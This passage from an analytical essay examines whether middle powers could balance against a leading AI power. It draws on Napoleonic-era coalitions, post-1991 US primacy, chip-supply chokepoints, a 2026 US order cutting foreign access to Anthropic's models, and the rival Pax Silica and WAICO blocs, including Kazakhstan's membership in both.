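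Austria and Russia tried again in 1805. Napoleon trapped an Austrian army at Ulm before the Russians could reach it, then beat both allies at Austerlitz in December. Prussia had stayed out, but it went to war the next year and lost most of its army at Jena before Russia could help. Russia made peace in 1807 after losing at Friedland, and Austria lost again in 1809, fighting almost alone on land in central Europe.

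France benefited from fighting its enemies separately, like the leader in the earlier example of two successive wars. Suppose a leader with a strength of 45 faces three followers with strengths of 20, 20 and 15. At m = 2, the leader has a 40 percent chance of beating the three if they fight together. If it can fight them one at a time without losing strength, it has a 63 percent chance of winning all three wars.

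Prussia's choice in 1805 resembles that of the bystander in Polborn and Polborn's model, who benefits from waiting if wars are moderately decisive but not if they are very decisive. Napoleon could destroy an army in a single day's battle. Prussia stayed out of the war in 1805, and he defeated it a year later.

The coalition that finally defeated France formed after Napoleon had lost most of his army in Russia in 1812. Two of France's nominal allies then changed sides, Prussia early in 1813 and Austria in August. The coalition therefore grew when France had weakened, not when it was strongest.

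Scholars disagree about what the earlier failures mean. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo, building on the historian Paul Schroeder, argue that European states mostly failed to balance against Napoleon before 1813 because his threats and rewards persuaded them to stay out or join him. Whiteneck replies that five of the seven states submitted only after losing to France on the battlefield, and that Spain had to choose between joining France and being destroyed.

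Whiteneck is right that a beaten state is not a willing partner, but this doesn't explain every case. Prussia had not fought France for ten years when it accepted Hanover as a reward from Napoleon in December 1805, though it was also under pressure from a victorious French army.

Whiteneck thinks the continental states' choices depended mainly on Britain. In a simple game, a state such as Austria decides whether to join a coalition, and France decides whether to offer it rewards or threaten it with punishment. The table ranks the outcomes for each side, where 4 is the best.

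| Outcome | Austria, without active British help | Austria, with active British help | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria stays out, France offers rewards | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Austria stays out, France threatens | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Austria joins, France offers rewards | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Austria joins, France threatens | 1 | 4 | 2 |

France does better by threatening, whatever Austria does. Austria expects this, so it joins if Britain is actively helping and otherwise stays out. Britain has to provide money, ships and troops, because promises are not enough.

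Whiteneck based the rankings on a reading of the same history that the game is supposed to explain, so the game illustrates the argument but does not test it. Active help did not guarantee success either. British subsidies helped bring Austria into the wars of 1805 and 1809, but Austria lost both.

Britain was the leading sea power throughout. An Austrian alliance with Britain therefore counts as balancing if France is considered the leader, but as bandwagoning if Britain is. Whiteneck sees the long-term pattern as bandwagoning with Britain, which fits Levy and Thompson's findings well. It also means that a coalition against one leading power may form around another. China is the only country that could plausibly anchor such a coalition against an American AI leader, and some of the middle powers whose help it would need are neighbours worried about China itself.

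### The coalition that did not form after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no equal. Many scholars expected the other great powers to combine against it, and Waltz called the situation "unnatural". No military coalition formed, and the main explanations for its absence differ on when one might form.

| Explanation | Why no military coalition formed | What might produce one |
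|---|---|---|
| The lead was too large | No coalition could have matched American power | Rivals catching up |
| Restraint | Other great powers did not feel threatened | More aggressive American behaviour |
| Distance and sea power | The United States did not seek its rivals' territory | A new threat to territory or political independence |
| Weaker resistance | States opposed American policy by other means | Failure of those means |

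The political scientist Layne attributes the first two explanations to "primacists", who think that American dominance can last. Layne describes the opposing view as a seemingly ironclad rule that other great powers always combine against hegemons and defeat them. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes a similar dispute between primacists and "restrainers", who expect the pursuit of hegemony to overextend the United States and provoke a reaction.

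Levy and Thompson see no puzzle, because in their view the theory does not apply to leading sea powers. Others say that states did resist, through "soft balancing", which means restraining the leader by measures short of a military alliance. In 1999 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said that all of France's foreign policy aimed at a world with several poles. Critics reply that soft balancing is just a new name for ordinary diplomatic friction. They have a point, because if every disagreement with the leader counts as balancing, no evidence could show that states had failed to balance.

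The explanations are hard to choose among because the United States was far ahead, far away and fairly restrained toward other great powers all at once. Russia and China also had nuclear weapons, so neither needed a coalition to deter an invasion. A state can also balance without allies by building up its own strength, which Waltz called internal balancing. China's large military expansion since the 1990s is an example to the extent that it was a response to American power.

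The table's implications for AI depend on why no coalition formed against the United States. If the size of the American lead prevented one, a growing AI lead should too. But if distance and restraint prevented it, an AI lead could provoke a coalition by making the United States seem dangerous in a way it did not before.

### How few cases there are

Few states came close to dominating Europe in the five centuries the data cover. The usual list is the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century, Louis XIV, revolutionary and Napoleonic France, and Germany in each of the two world wars. These about five attempts are not fully independent, because Britain opposed the last four and statesmen drew on their predecessors' experience.

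Even if we count all five as cases where a coalition formed, coalitions could still often fail to form. If the true chance of a coalition were only 55 percent, five out of five would still occur about one time in twenty.

There is even less evidence on sea power. Levy and Thompson name only the Netherlands, Britain and the United States as leading sea powers since the seventeenth century. Three of the eight studies in *The Balance of Power in World History* concern the Greek and Roman world, so they also overlap. The period after 1991 adds one case. Levy and Thompson think the patterns of the last five centuries arose from a distinctive set of arrangements and probably don't generalise to other systems.

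### What carries over to an AI lead

An AI lead that consists mainly of better products resembles sea power. The leader wants customers abroad, other countries want what it sells, and its success does not put an army on anyone's border. As long as that remains true, the history of sea powers suggests that the leader will have more allies than enemies.

Military AI could change this by extending the leader's offensive reach. The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that states lose less strength over distance as transport, communications and weapons improve, which makes expansion easier. Cyber-attacks lose almost no strength over distance. If AI allowed a state to disable a distant country's power grid or find its hidden missiles, the ocean between them would offer little protection. Walt measures threat by a state's total power, nearness, offensive capability and apparent intentions.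 AI could raise the leader's offensive capability and make nearness matter less, even if the leader's intentions stayed the same.

Other states might not notice the change in time. The French threat was obvious in 1800, when French troops were 40 miles from Vienna. Germany's intentions in the 1930s were less clear. Robert Kaufman argues that Hitler gave ample warning and that democracies were slow to respond. Walt answers that Hitler's aims were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. On either account, the democracies responded firmly only after Germany had annexed Austria and dismantled Czechoslovakia. A leader in AI could make a decisive advance inside its own data centres, without seizing territory or anything else that would alarm other governments in the same way.

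The European record is least reassuring about how quickly coalitions succeed. Austria lost four wars against France before it was on the winning side, and Prussia did not adapt its army to mass warfare until near the end of these wars. Their coalition succeeded because defeated states survived and could try again. A leader that gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI could stop its rivals from trying again.

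Russia and the United States helped preserve the European balance of power because they had large resources that earlier contests had not drawn on. The competition over AI is already global, so the states now behind the leader could not expect similar outside help and would have to form any coalition themselves.

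## Can middle powers add up their AI strength, or only withhold what the leader needs?

Middle powers can weaken an AI leader's position in two ways. They can pool their computing power, researchers and money, which strengthens any coalition they join. They can also stop supplying something the leader needs, such as chips or the machines that make them, which weakens the leader or slows its growth.

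In the running example, the odds depend only on the ratio of the two sides' strengths, so weakening one side can shift the odds as much as strengthening the other. The table shows this for a middle power that could cut the leader's strength by a third by withholding an input it supplies.

| Middle power's choice | Strengths | Leader's chance of winning | Most the leader can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
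| Does nothing | 45 against 35 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Joins the rival | 45 against 55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Withholds the input | 30 against 35 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Does both | 30 against 55 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

Withholding the input limits the leader slightly more than joining the war does, even though it leaves the leader with better odds in the war. A middle power that doesn't fight has no war losses for the leader to exploit. But it would lose the trade, which the table doesn't include.

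Withholding many inputs would slow the leader's growth more than it would reduce its present strength. If a country stopped selling chipmaking machines, the leader's existing chips would keep running. In the earlier example, the leader rises from 45 to 60 percent of all strength over six periods. If an embargo stopped its growth for three of those periods, it would have 52.5 percent at the end of the six and could demand 0.65 from the followers instead of 0.79. Once growth resumed, it would still reach 60 percent, but three periods later than it would have without the embargo.

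### The cut-off of June 2026

The leader can also withhold access to its AI models. In 2026 the American company Anthropic began letting public bodies in fifteen partner countries use Mythos, its strongest AI model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. The order included foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government feared that hostile users could get around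 Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness it had been shown was narrow, and that other public models could already do the same things.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its new models before release.

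The episode shows that the United States could easily carry out a threat to cut off its allies, but not that it wants to make such a threat. Anton Leicht argued at the time that the target was a domestic security problem and that the allies were collateral damage. The order also harmed the United States, because American customers lost access too. If AI companies learn to check nationality, a future order could spare Americans and would be easier to sustain.

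It also showed how quickly the leader can act on its threat. Anthropic's customers lost access almost at once, whereas an embargo on chipmaking machines might take years to slow American AI much. A middle power that started such a contest could go without the best models for a long time before its own embargo had much effect.

The leader has a reason for restraint, however. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a dominant country that gets its way by threatening to disrupt trade and finance. Other countries respond by reducing their dependence on it, which weakens its power. The dominant country can therefore gain by committing to limit its coercion. The June order probably had the opposite effect, since it gave every ally a reason to look for alternatives.

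### A joint frontier model

The most ambitious alternative is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. Within days of the order, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. He warned that his figures could be off by a lot but thought the order of magnitude was right.

| Item | Estimated cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced AI chips and data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
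| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other spending to limit domestic opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Temporary computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to write code in the first 18 months | 3 |

Leicht told Reed that he expected the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, the cost would reach about $600 billion by the end of 2026. Speed matters partly because the project would have to learn American companies' methods by hiring their researchers, and each researcher knows less as the companies divide their work into more compartments.

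The original estimate comes to $125 billion a year. Brookings reports that five American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Much of that pays for serving customers, which a research project would not need to do at first, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Europe's actual plans are a more discouraging comparison. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money.

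Even a successful project might not improve the followers' position for long. Suppose it raised the middle power's strength from 20 to 30. A coalition with the second power would then have 65 instead of 55, and the leader could demand 0.42 of the prize instead of 0.50. But if the leader's strength also grew by 18 percent during the four years, the ratio between the two sides would not change.

The project would also have to survive American opposition. Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, because Britain, Japan and South Korea depend too heavily on American protection to be reliable members. The United States could try to lure any member away with investment and exemptions from export controls. Leicht therefore suggests that members hand over most of their contribution at the start, in a form they cannot take back if they leave.

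The greatest difficulty is that the chips would come from Nvidia, an American company whose exports Washington can block. To prevent this, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would respond to a block by withholding chipmaking machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Nvidia needs these inputs to stay in business, so it would have a strong reason to lobby Washington on the coalition's behalf.

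Pooling strength therefore depends on being able to withhold something. Leicht acknowledges that the shield would use up leverage that middle powers could otherwise use to secure access to American models. The shield also relies on the Americans thinking that the project will fail and is not worth a fight, which would become harder to believe as the project began to succeed. If Japan and South Korea stayed out, the coalition would have less to withhold, and withholding much of what it had would take a long time to hurt.

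Leicht rejects the cheaper option of building a model that stays a few months behind the best. He argues that such a model won't protect anyone if the United States restricts access to the best models, and that countries would do better to import the best models if it does not. The June cut-off partly supports him. Anthropic's older models remained available throughout, so a model slightly behind the frontier would have added little. But it would have been valuable if the United States had cut off the older models too, and Leicht gives too little weight to protection against that risk.

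He doubts that governments will pay for the full project. A reply by guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

### What the leader cannot easily replace

Middle powers already control several chokepoints, which are AI inputs that have few suppliers and that buyers cannot quickly replace. Ahmed and Chorev (2026) argue in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the gap between middle powers and the leaders may grow, but that the leaders will still depend on outside resources and other countries. The next table lists the main examples, with a rough judgement of how soon an embargo on each would hurt an American AI programme.

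| Input | Main middle-power suppliers | How soon an embargo would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | The Netherlands | Slowly, since existing machines keep working until they need parts or service |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea | Within months |
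| Minerals and energy for data centres | Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries, among others | Varies, and other suppliers often exist |
| Factories and robots that turn AI's designs into goods | Germany, Japan and South Korea | Only once AI is transforming industry |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest company that makes chips for other companies. These positions are much stronger than being able to offer a site with cheap electricity, which many countries can do.

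Leicht argued for the last row in an earlier essay. If advanced AI multiplies what an economy can produce, a leader also needs a large industrial base. Suppose the leader has an industrial base of 30 and its AI triples output, while the rival has a base of 40 and its AI raises output by a factor of 2.5. The rival then produces 100 and the leader only 90. An ally with an industrial base of 15 would raise the leader's side to 135. Without that ally, the leader would need AI that multiplies output by more than 3.33 to get ahead.

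Brookings also recommends specialising, but to protect middle powers from foreign pressure. China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so middle powers are unlikely to win on price or scale. Brookings says they should instead supply AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers care which country's laws the operator must obey. This would provide that protection, but it would give middle powers little to withhold from the United States.

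Brookings proposes that middle powers share the cost of large training runs and data centres, keep control of how they use AI at home, and make sure they can move their work between providers. Chatham House cites Japan as a country that already mixes suppliers, since it relies on American chips and cloud services but invests in its own Japanese-language models. Mixing suppliers requires a lot of expertise, and a country that buys from everyone may find that the United States, China and Europe all distrust it.

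### When withholding would matter most

The value of these strategies depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in October 2026, focus on how fast the best systems improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-source models. Together these two variables define four possible worlds, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

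Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. Computing power drives big improvements, and companies learn to stop competitors from copying them, including by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has good reason to restrict its best systems, which may have dangerous military and cyber capabilities.

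A coalition's power to withhold is greatest when the leader is pulling ahead quickly. In the six-period example, where the leader gained 2.5 percentage points of total strength per period, a three-period embargo reduced what it could demand by 0.14. If the leader were gaining only half a percentage point per period, the same embargo would reduce its demand by only 0.03. Delaying the leader would also achieve little if followers could quickly copy each advance, because it would then gain little on them even when progress was fast.

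But losing access to the leader's models would also hurt a coalition most in Chokepoint World. The leader could answer the coalition's strongest threat with its own strongest threat, so the coalition's net gain could be smaller than its control of chip supplies suggests. Pooling has a similar problem, since a joint frontier model would be most valuable in the world where catching up with the leader was hardest.

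Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that chokepoints are worth having in almost every scenario and most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers' standing, which makes them good insurance. If progress is slow and the gap is small, a country might gain more from putting AI to use quickly than from holding chokepoints. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, call this the race that middle powers can still lead.

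### Could the leader find another supplier?

A chokepoint gives a supplier much less power once the buyer has a modest second source. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of an input's entire supply. The same reasoning applies to a middle power that supplies the leader. If a supplier with 95 percent of a market stops selling, its customers keep 5 percent of their supply, compared with 20 percent, or four times as much, if the supplier's share is 80 percent. The United States could therefore weaken a chokepoint considerably without replacing most of its imports.

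Sources disagree on how long that would take. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts domestic replacements within a few years, but *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, describes concentrated control of the inputs to a technology with many uses as "a durable form of economic power". ASML's monopoly suggests that some inputs are very hard to replace. But advanced AI could itself speed up the search for substitutes, so chokepoints may not last as long as past experience suggests.

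A leader can also buy the supplier. Google acquired the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers this a major strategic loss for Britain and advises governments to give themselves the power to block such sales. New chokepoints are hard to create deliberately, because nobody knows which companies will be as important in the 2030s as ASML and TSMC are today.

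### Could the suppliers withstand retaliation?

An embargo improves the coalition's odds only if it weakens the leader proportionally more than retaliation weakens the coalition. Suppose the embargo cuts the leader's strength by a third, from 45 to 30, and retaliation cuts the coalition's by a third, from 55 to about 37. The ratio of their strengths is unchanged, so the leader's chance of winning is still 0.40, although both sides are worse off.

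The United States has many ways to retaliate. Brookings expects that the United States could restrict exports of AI chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its military alliances to discourage countries from joining a coalition. It could also retaliate outside technology. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American economic power relies on financial services, and a country cannot protect its access to those by building data centres.

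Suppliers are also vulnerable because they need the leader's products. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates how vulnerable countries are to a sudden halt in trade, and uses these estimates to measure each country's power over the others. A country that controls a vital input may therefore have little power over a customer if it depends on that customer more than the customer depends on it. Japan, for example, supplies materials and equipment for chipmaking, but Noetra, its main project to develop AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

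American law also covers some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology. Washington can use this to stop suppliers from selling to China, but can't easily use it to make them sell to the United States. The law therefore weakens these countries' threats to supply China more than their threats to stop supplying the United States.

The main reason to think both sides would avoid such a fight is that it could make China the strongest state. An embargo that cut the United States from 45 to 30 would put it behind China, at 35. The United States would have a strong reason to settle before that happened. So would a middle power that feared China, such as South Korea or Japan, because carrying out its threat could mostly help China.

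Leicht and Brookings disagree about how openly to use this leverage. Leicht would have the coalition make an explicit threat but demand only that the United States keep selling it chips. Brookings warns that treating supplies as weapons would invite a confrontation, and hopes that making mutual dependence more visible will encourage restraint. Brookings' approach is safer as long as the United States is not trying to cut anyone off. But if it did try, allies that had never discussed a joint response would struggle to organise one in time.

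Closer ties with American companies might make a cut-off less likely. According to Forethought, hosting these companies' data centres would give the companies more leverage against the US government. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that tying Europe's industry to American AI companies would make it more dependent. The outcome probably depends on which side could leave more easily. A data centre in Europe is costly for its American owner to abandon, but a factory redesigned around one company's model may be just as costly to convert.

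### What cheap Chinese models change

Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best are close to the frontier and cost very little to obtain. This weakens the leader's counter-threat, because a country that loses access to American models can switch to a Chinese one, and nobody can recall a copy it has already downloaded.

Suppose access to the best models is worth 0.10 of the prize to a middle power, and an open model provides 80% of that benefit. If the middle power were cut off, it would lose 0.02 of the prize. If open models fell further behind the best ones and provided 30% of the benefit, it would lose 0.07. Open models would therefore protect middle powers least in Chokepoint World, where they would most need that protection.

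Cheap general-purpose models also weaken the case for middle powers to build a joint model. Brookings points out that there is less commercial reason to spend heavily on another general-purpose model when a similar one is almost free. Many users don't need the best system. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

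The protection may not last. Developers behind the frontier often catch up by studying and distilling the best public models, and Leicht expects the gap to widen if American companies stop releasing their best models. China could also stop giving its own models away, and other countries' copies would slowly become obsolete. Running any large model also takes a lot of computing power, so a country that relied on American chips would still be exposed.

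Washington may also object to a middle power adopting Chinese models, so a country that adopted them to protect itself from an American cut-off could make one more likely. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two dominant countries competing for influence over the rest of the world. In one strategy it studies, called containment, a dominant country limits its sales to its rival and presses other countries to stop buying the rival's products.

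Middle powers could instead release their own open models soon after each American advance. This would shrink the frontier premium for everyone, without relying on China. But Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the United States was unlikely to accept this. American companies would have only about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut them, and terrorists and hostile states could download it too. So the coalition would again need something to withhold before it could safely build anything.

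## How are countries aligning between the American and Chinese AI blocs?

By late 2026, the United States and China had each gathered a group of countries around its own approach to AI. The American group, Pax Silica, deals mainly with supply chains, while the Chinese group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), deals mainly with standards, safety and wider access to AI. Neither commits its members to fight for one another, so joining one is not choosing a side in the sense of the earlier models.

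### Pax Silica

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded Pax Silica in December 2025 by signing a joint declaration. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026, including India and the European Union. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU wanted more secure chip supplies and new opportunities for European business.

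The main benefit Pax Silica offers is access to technology. In the full text, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to everything from AI models to chips. They promise only to try, and the text sets no timetable or guaranteed quantity.

In return, signatories are supposed to coordinate how they enforce their rules on sensitive technology, cooperate on investment security, and act against unfair dumping by other countries. They also intend to build only data centres and networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". Few readers would doubt that this means China, though the declaration never mentions it.

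A separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories by August, so at least ten countries had signed it without signing the declaration. One was Estonia, which became only an observer of Pax Silica, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). The statement commits signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that took this commitment seriously would find it hard to join the middle-power agreement described earlier, which would set red lines for AI research.

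Some members have received more tangible benefits. IANS's *AI security* (2026) reports that Panama is getting $50 million for an AI logistics platform, that Stanford University is helping to develop a course in advanced manufacturing, and that the Philippines will host an economic security zone. These projects are modest for an industry where a single data-centre deal can be worth billions.

Kazakhstan and several other countries joined at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, while the June order against foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models was still in force. They signed up for trusted access when even the founding members had lost some of theirs. The new members may have hoped that membership would protect them from the next cut-off, but the declaration contains no such guarantee.

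### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, but no country formally announced it would join until a year later. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding treaty in Shanghai. Twelve were Asian and ten were African, and the others included Russia, Brazil and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the treaty, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports. The organisation was not yet fully operational.

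The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the United Nations Charter and promotes global AI governance. The organization also aims to widen access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Before the signing, Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reported that a draft of the treaty limited cooperation to civilian purposes.

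WAICO seems to require little of its members. Kazakhstan's published summary of its obligations doesn't mention sharing data, providing computing power, buying particular products or handling controlled technology, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty |
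| Size | 25 signatories (August 2026) | 38 founding members (November 2026) |
| What members are offered | An effort to provide access to the whole range of AI technology, plus some investment projects | Wider access to AI, and a voice in standards and governance |
| What members are asked to do | Coordinate technology controls and investment security, and keep networks free from countries of concern | Cooperate on standards, safety and governance for civilian AI |

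The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, but carrying it out would require bigger changes from members than WAICO's binding treaty, whose aims are broad and undemanding. For example, a country that removed Chinese equipment from its networks would have to pay for replacements and might face Chinese retaliation.

China's most valuable offer to poorer countries is probably its open-weight models, which they can download whether or not they join WAICO. But China is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026). If it imposed them, WAICO membership might become more valuable, because China could exempt its partners.

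### Which countries are still open to offers?

The countries that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain lean towards the United States. Japan and South Korea were founding signatories of Pax Silica, and representatives of the Netherlands and Taiwan attended its first summit. WAICO has more members than Pax Silica, but few of them other than China make anything that would be hard for an AI programme to replace.

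In ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly says the two powers' messages differ because Washington already has a powerful network of allies, while Beijing has to court other countries to build an alternative. This gives influence to what Chan calls "swing countries".

How much influence middle powers have depends on how much strength is still uncommitted. In the running example, the middle power could bring its whole 20 to either side, and its choice moved the chance of a win for the leader's side by 0.37. Suppose instead that countries with 15 of that 20 already support the leader, leaving only 5 uncommitted. At m = 2, the leader's side would win with probability 0.78 if the last 5 joined it and 0.69 if they joined the rival. That difference is only 0.08, so neither power should be willing to offer nearly as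 much for their support.

This calculation makes the far too strong assumption that every supplier that has signed the declaration would fight for the United States. Australia or Japan might fight in some circumstances because of older defence treaties, but signing Pax Silica adds no such obligation. If none of the signatories fought, the leader would be back to 45 against 35, and all of the middle power's support would still be uncommitted.

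### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica documents in Washington on 25 June and the WAICO treaty in Shanghai on 16 July. The country has about 21 million people and does not make advanced chips or leading AI models, but it has minerals, cheap electricity and a location between China and Europe.

Kazakhstan's most important export for this purpose is uranium. The country mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American civilian reactors received that year, according to The Times of Central Asia. It also hopes to produce gallium and tungsten, which buyers want from sources outside China, but those projects have not begun production.

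The Kazakh government wants to do more than export raw materials. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists the benefits the government hopes to gain from joining, including investment, technology transfer, data centres and factories that make parts for batteries and semiconductors. The government also hopes WAICO will give it a say in regional and global AI standards.

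Kazakhstan has attracted money from both blocs. In 2026 it signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chip company Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials quoted by ABC News.

These two figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a ceiling on what investors may spend over several years, while the second covers a single year and isn't limited to AI. The Chinese money also arrived before WAICO existed. Similarly, Kazakhstan and the United States signed a memorandum on critical minerals in November 2025, a month before Pax Silica began. It covers processing plants, technology transfer and access to the American market, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakh Foreign Minister Participates in the Critical Minerals Ministerial*. So Kazakhstan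 was already benefiting from both powers before it joined either group, and its membership may be more a result of those relationships than a cause.

Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging" and that Kazakhstan does not want to have to choose between the American and Chinese blocs. Hedging means keeping useful ties with both sides so that a break with either does less damage. This fits Kazakhstan's long-standing foreign policy in energy, mining and transport.

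### The American warning

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter warned that they could lose their place in the American initiative if they joined a competing one. A US official said partners "can't have it both ways", according to bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026).

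By late October the department was saying much the same in public. It told the Associated Press that no country could be a trusted partner while "substantively engaging" in projects that promote a rival vision for superintelligence. The Trump administration now prefers that word for AI in general. The department didn't define substantive engagement, which leaves room for compromise. For example, a country might be able to attend WAICO's meetings but not use its technical standards in a data centre full of American chips.

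Kazakhstan gave both powers non-exclusive support in exchange for benefits. The warning is meant to make that support exclusive, and so more valuable to the power receiving it, without offering Kazakhstan more in return.

Whether this works depends on how likely Kazakhstan thinks the United States is to carry out the threat. Suppose Pax Silica is worth $6 billion to Kazakhstan, and leaving WAICO would cost it $5 billion, mostly in lost trade and goodwill with China. Kazakhstan should then leave WAICO only if it sees more than an 83 percent chance that the United States would otherwise expel it. If leaving would cost only $2 billion, a 33 percent chance would be enough. (These amounts are invented for illustration.)

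Kazakhstan would probably lose a lot by leaving WAICO. China is a neighbour and one of its largest trading partners. President Tokayev was in Shanghai when Kazakhstan joined, and the next day he gave a speech praising China's achievements in AI (President of Kazakhstan, *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, told The Times of Central Asia that American pressure would probably fail.

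The United States also has reasons not to expel Kazakhstan. It wants the country's minerals, and expulsion would push a major uranium supplier closer to China. In January, before WAICO existed, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said of countries with close ties to China that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity", and distinguished minerals from chip manufacturing. A likely compromise is that Kazakhstan stays in both groups, sells minerals to the United States, and has less access to the most sensitive technology.

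### Other swing countries

Kazakhstan may not be the only member of both groups. Qatar had joined Pax Silica by June, and the Kazakh AI ministry lists Qatar among the countries that signed the WAICO treaty, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If Washington enforced its warning against Kazakhstan but not Qatar, other countries would conclude they could negotiate exceptions.

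Indonesia, by contrast, has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, though its coordinating minister for economic affairs signed the WAICO treaty. The American warning is easier to enforce against a non-member, because the United States only has to refuse to admit it, which would not harm any existing project. But Indonesia also has less to lose by ignoring the warning, because it would give up only the prospect of membership.

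A country's membership in one group may be a poor guide to its other relationships, as India shows. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026. Some commentators saw the group as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, though the State Department always described it as more about AI than chips, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis. India also maintains friendly relations with Russia, attracts large Chinese investments, buys advanced American weapons and is building a technology partnership with Germany. It would therefore be rash to assume that India's AI strength would be on the American side in a war.

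### Carney's call for a third group

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called on middle powers to act together instead of depending on the United States or China. The leaders of Germany and Finland set out similar ideas. *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good* (Dye, 2026) compares the proposal to the Non-Aligned Movement, in which mostly newly independent countries refused to join either side in the Cold War and played the two off against each other for money and technology.

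Today's middle powers would start with much more, including leading universities, advanced militaries and a large share of the world's capital. Together they account for most of the world's economy and population. They also share an interest in not depending on two powers that have both used trade to coerce other countries. Dye therefore expects them to cooperate more, and the European Union's trade agreements with India and with South American countries are early signs of this.

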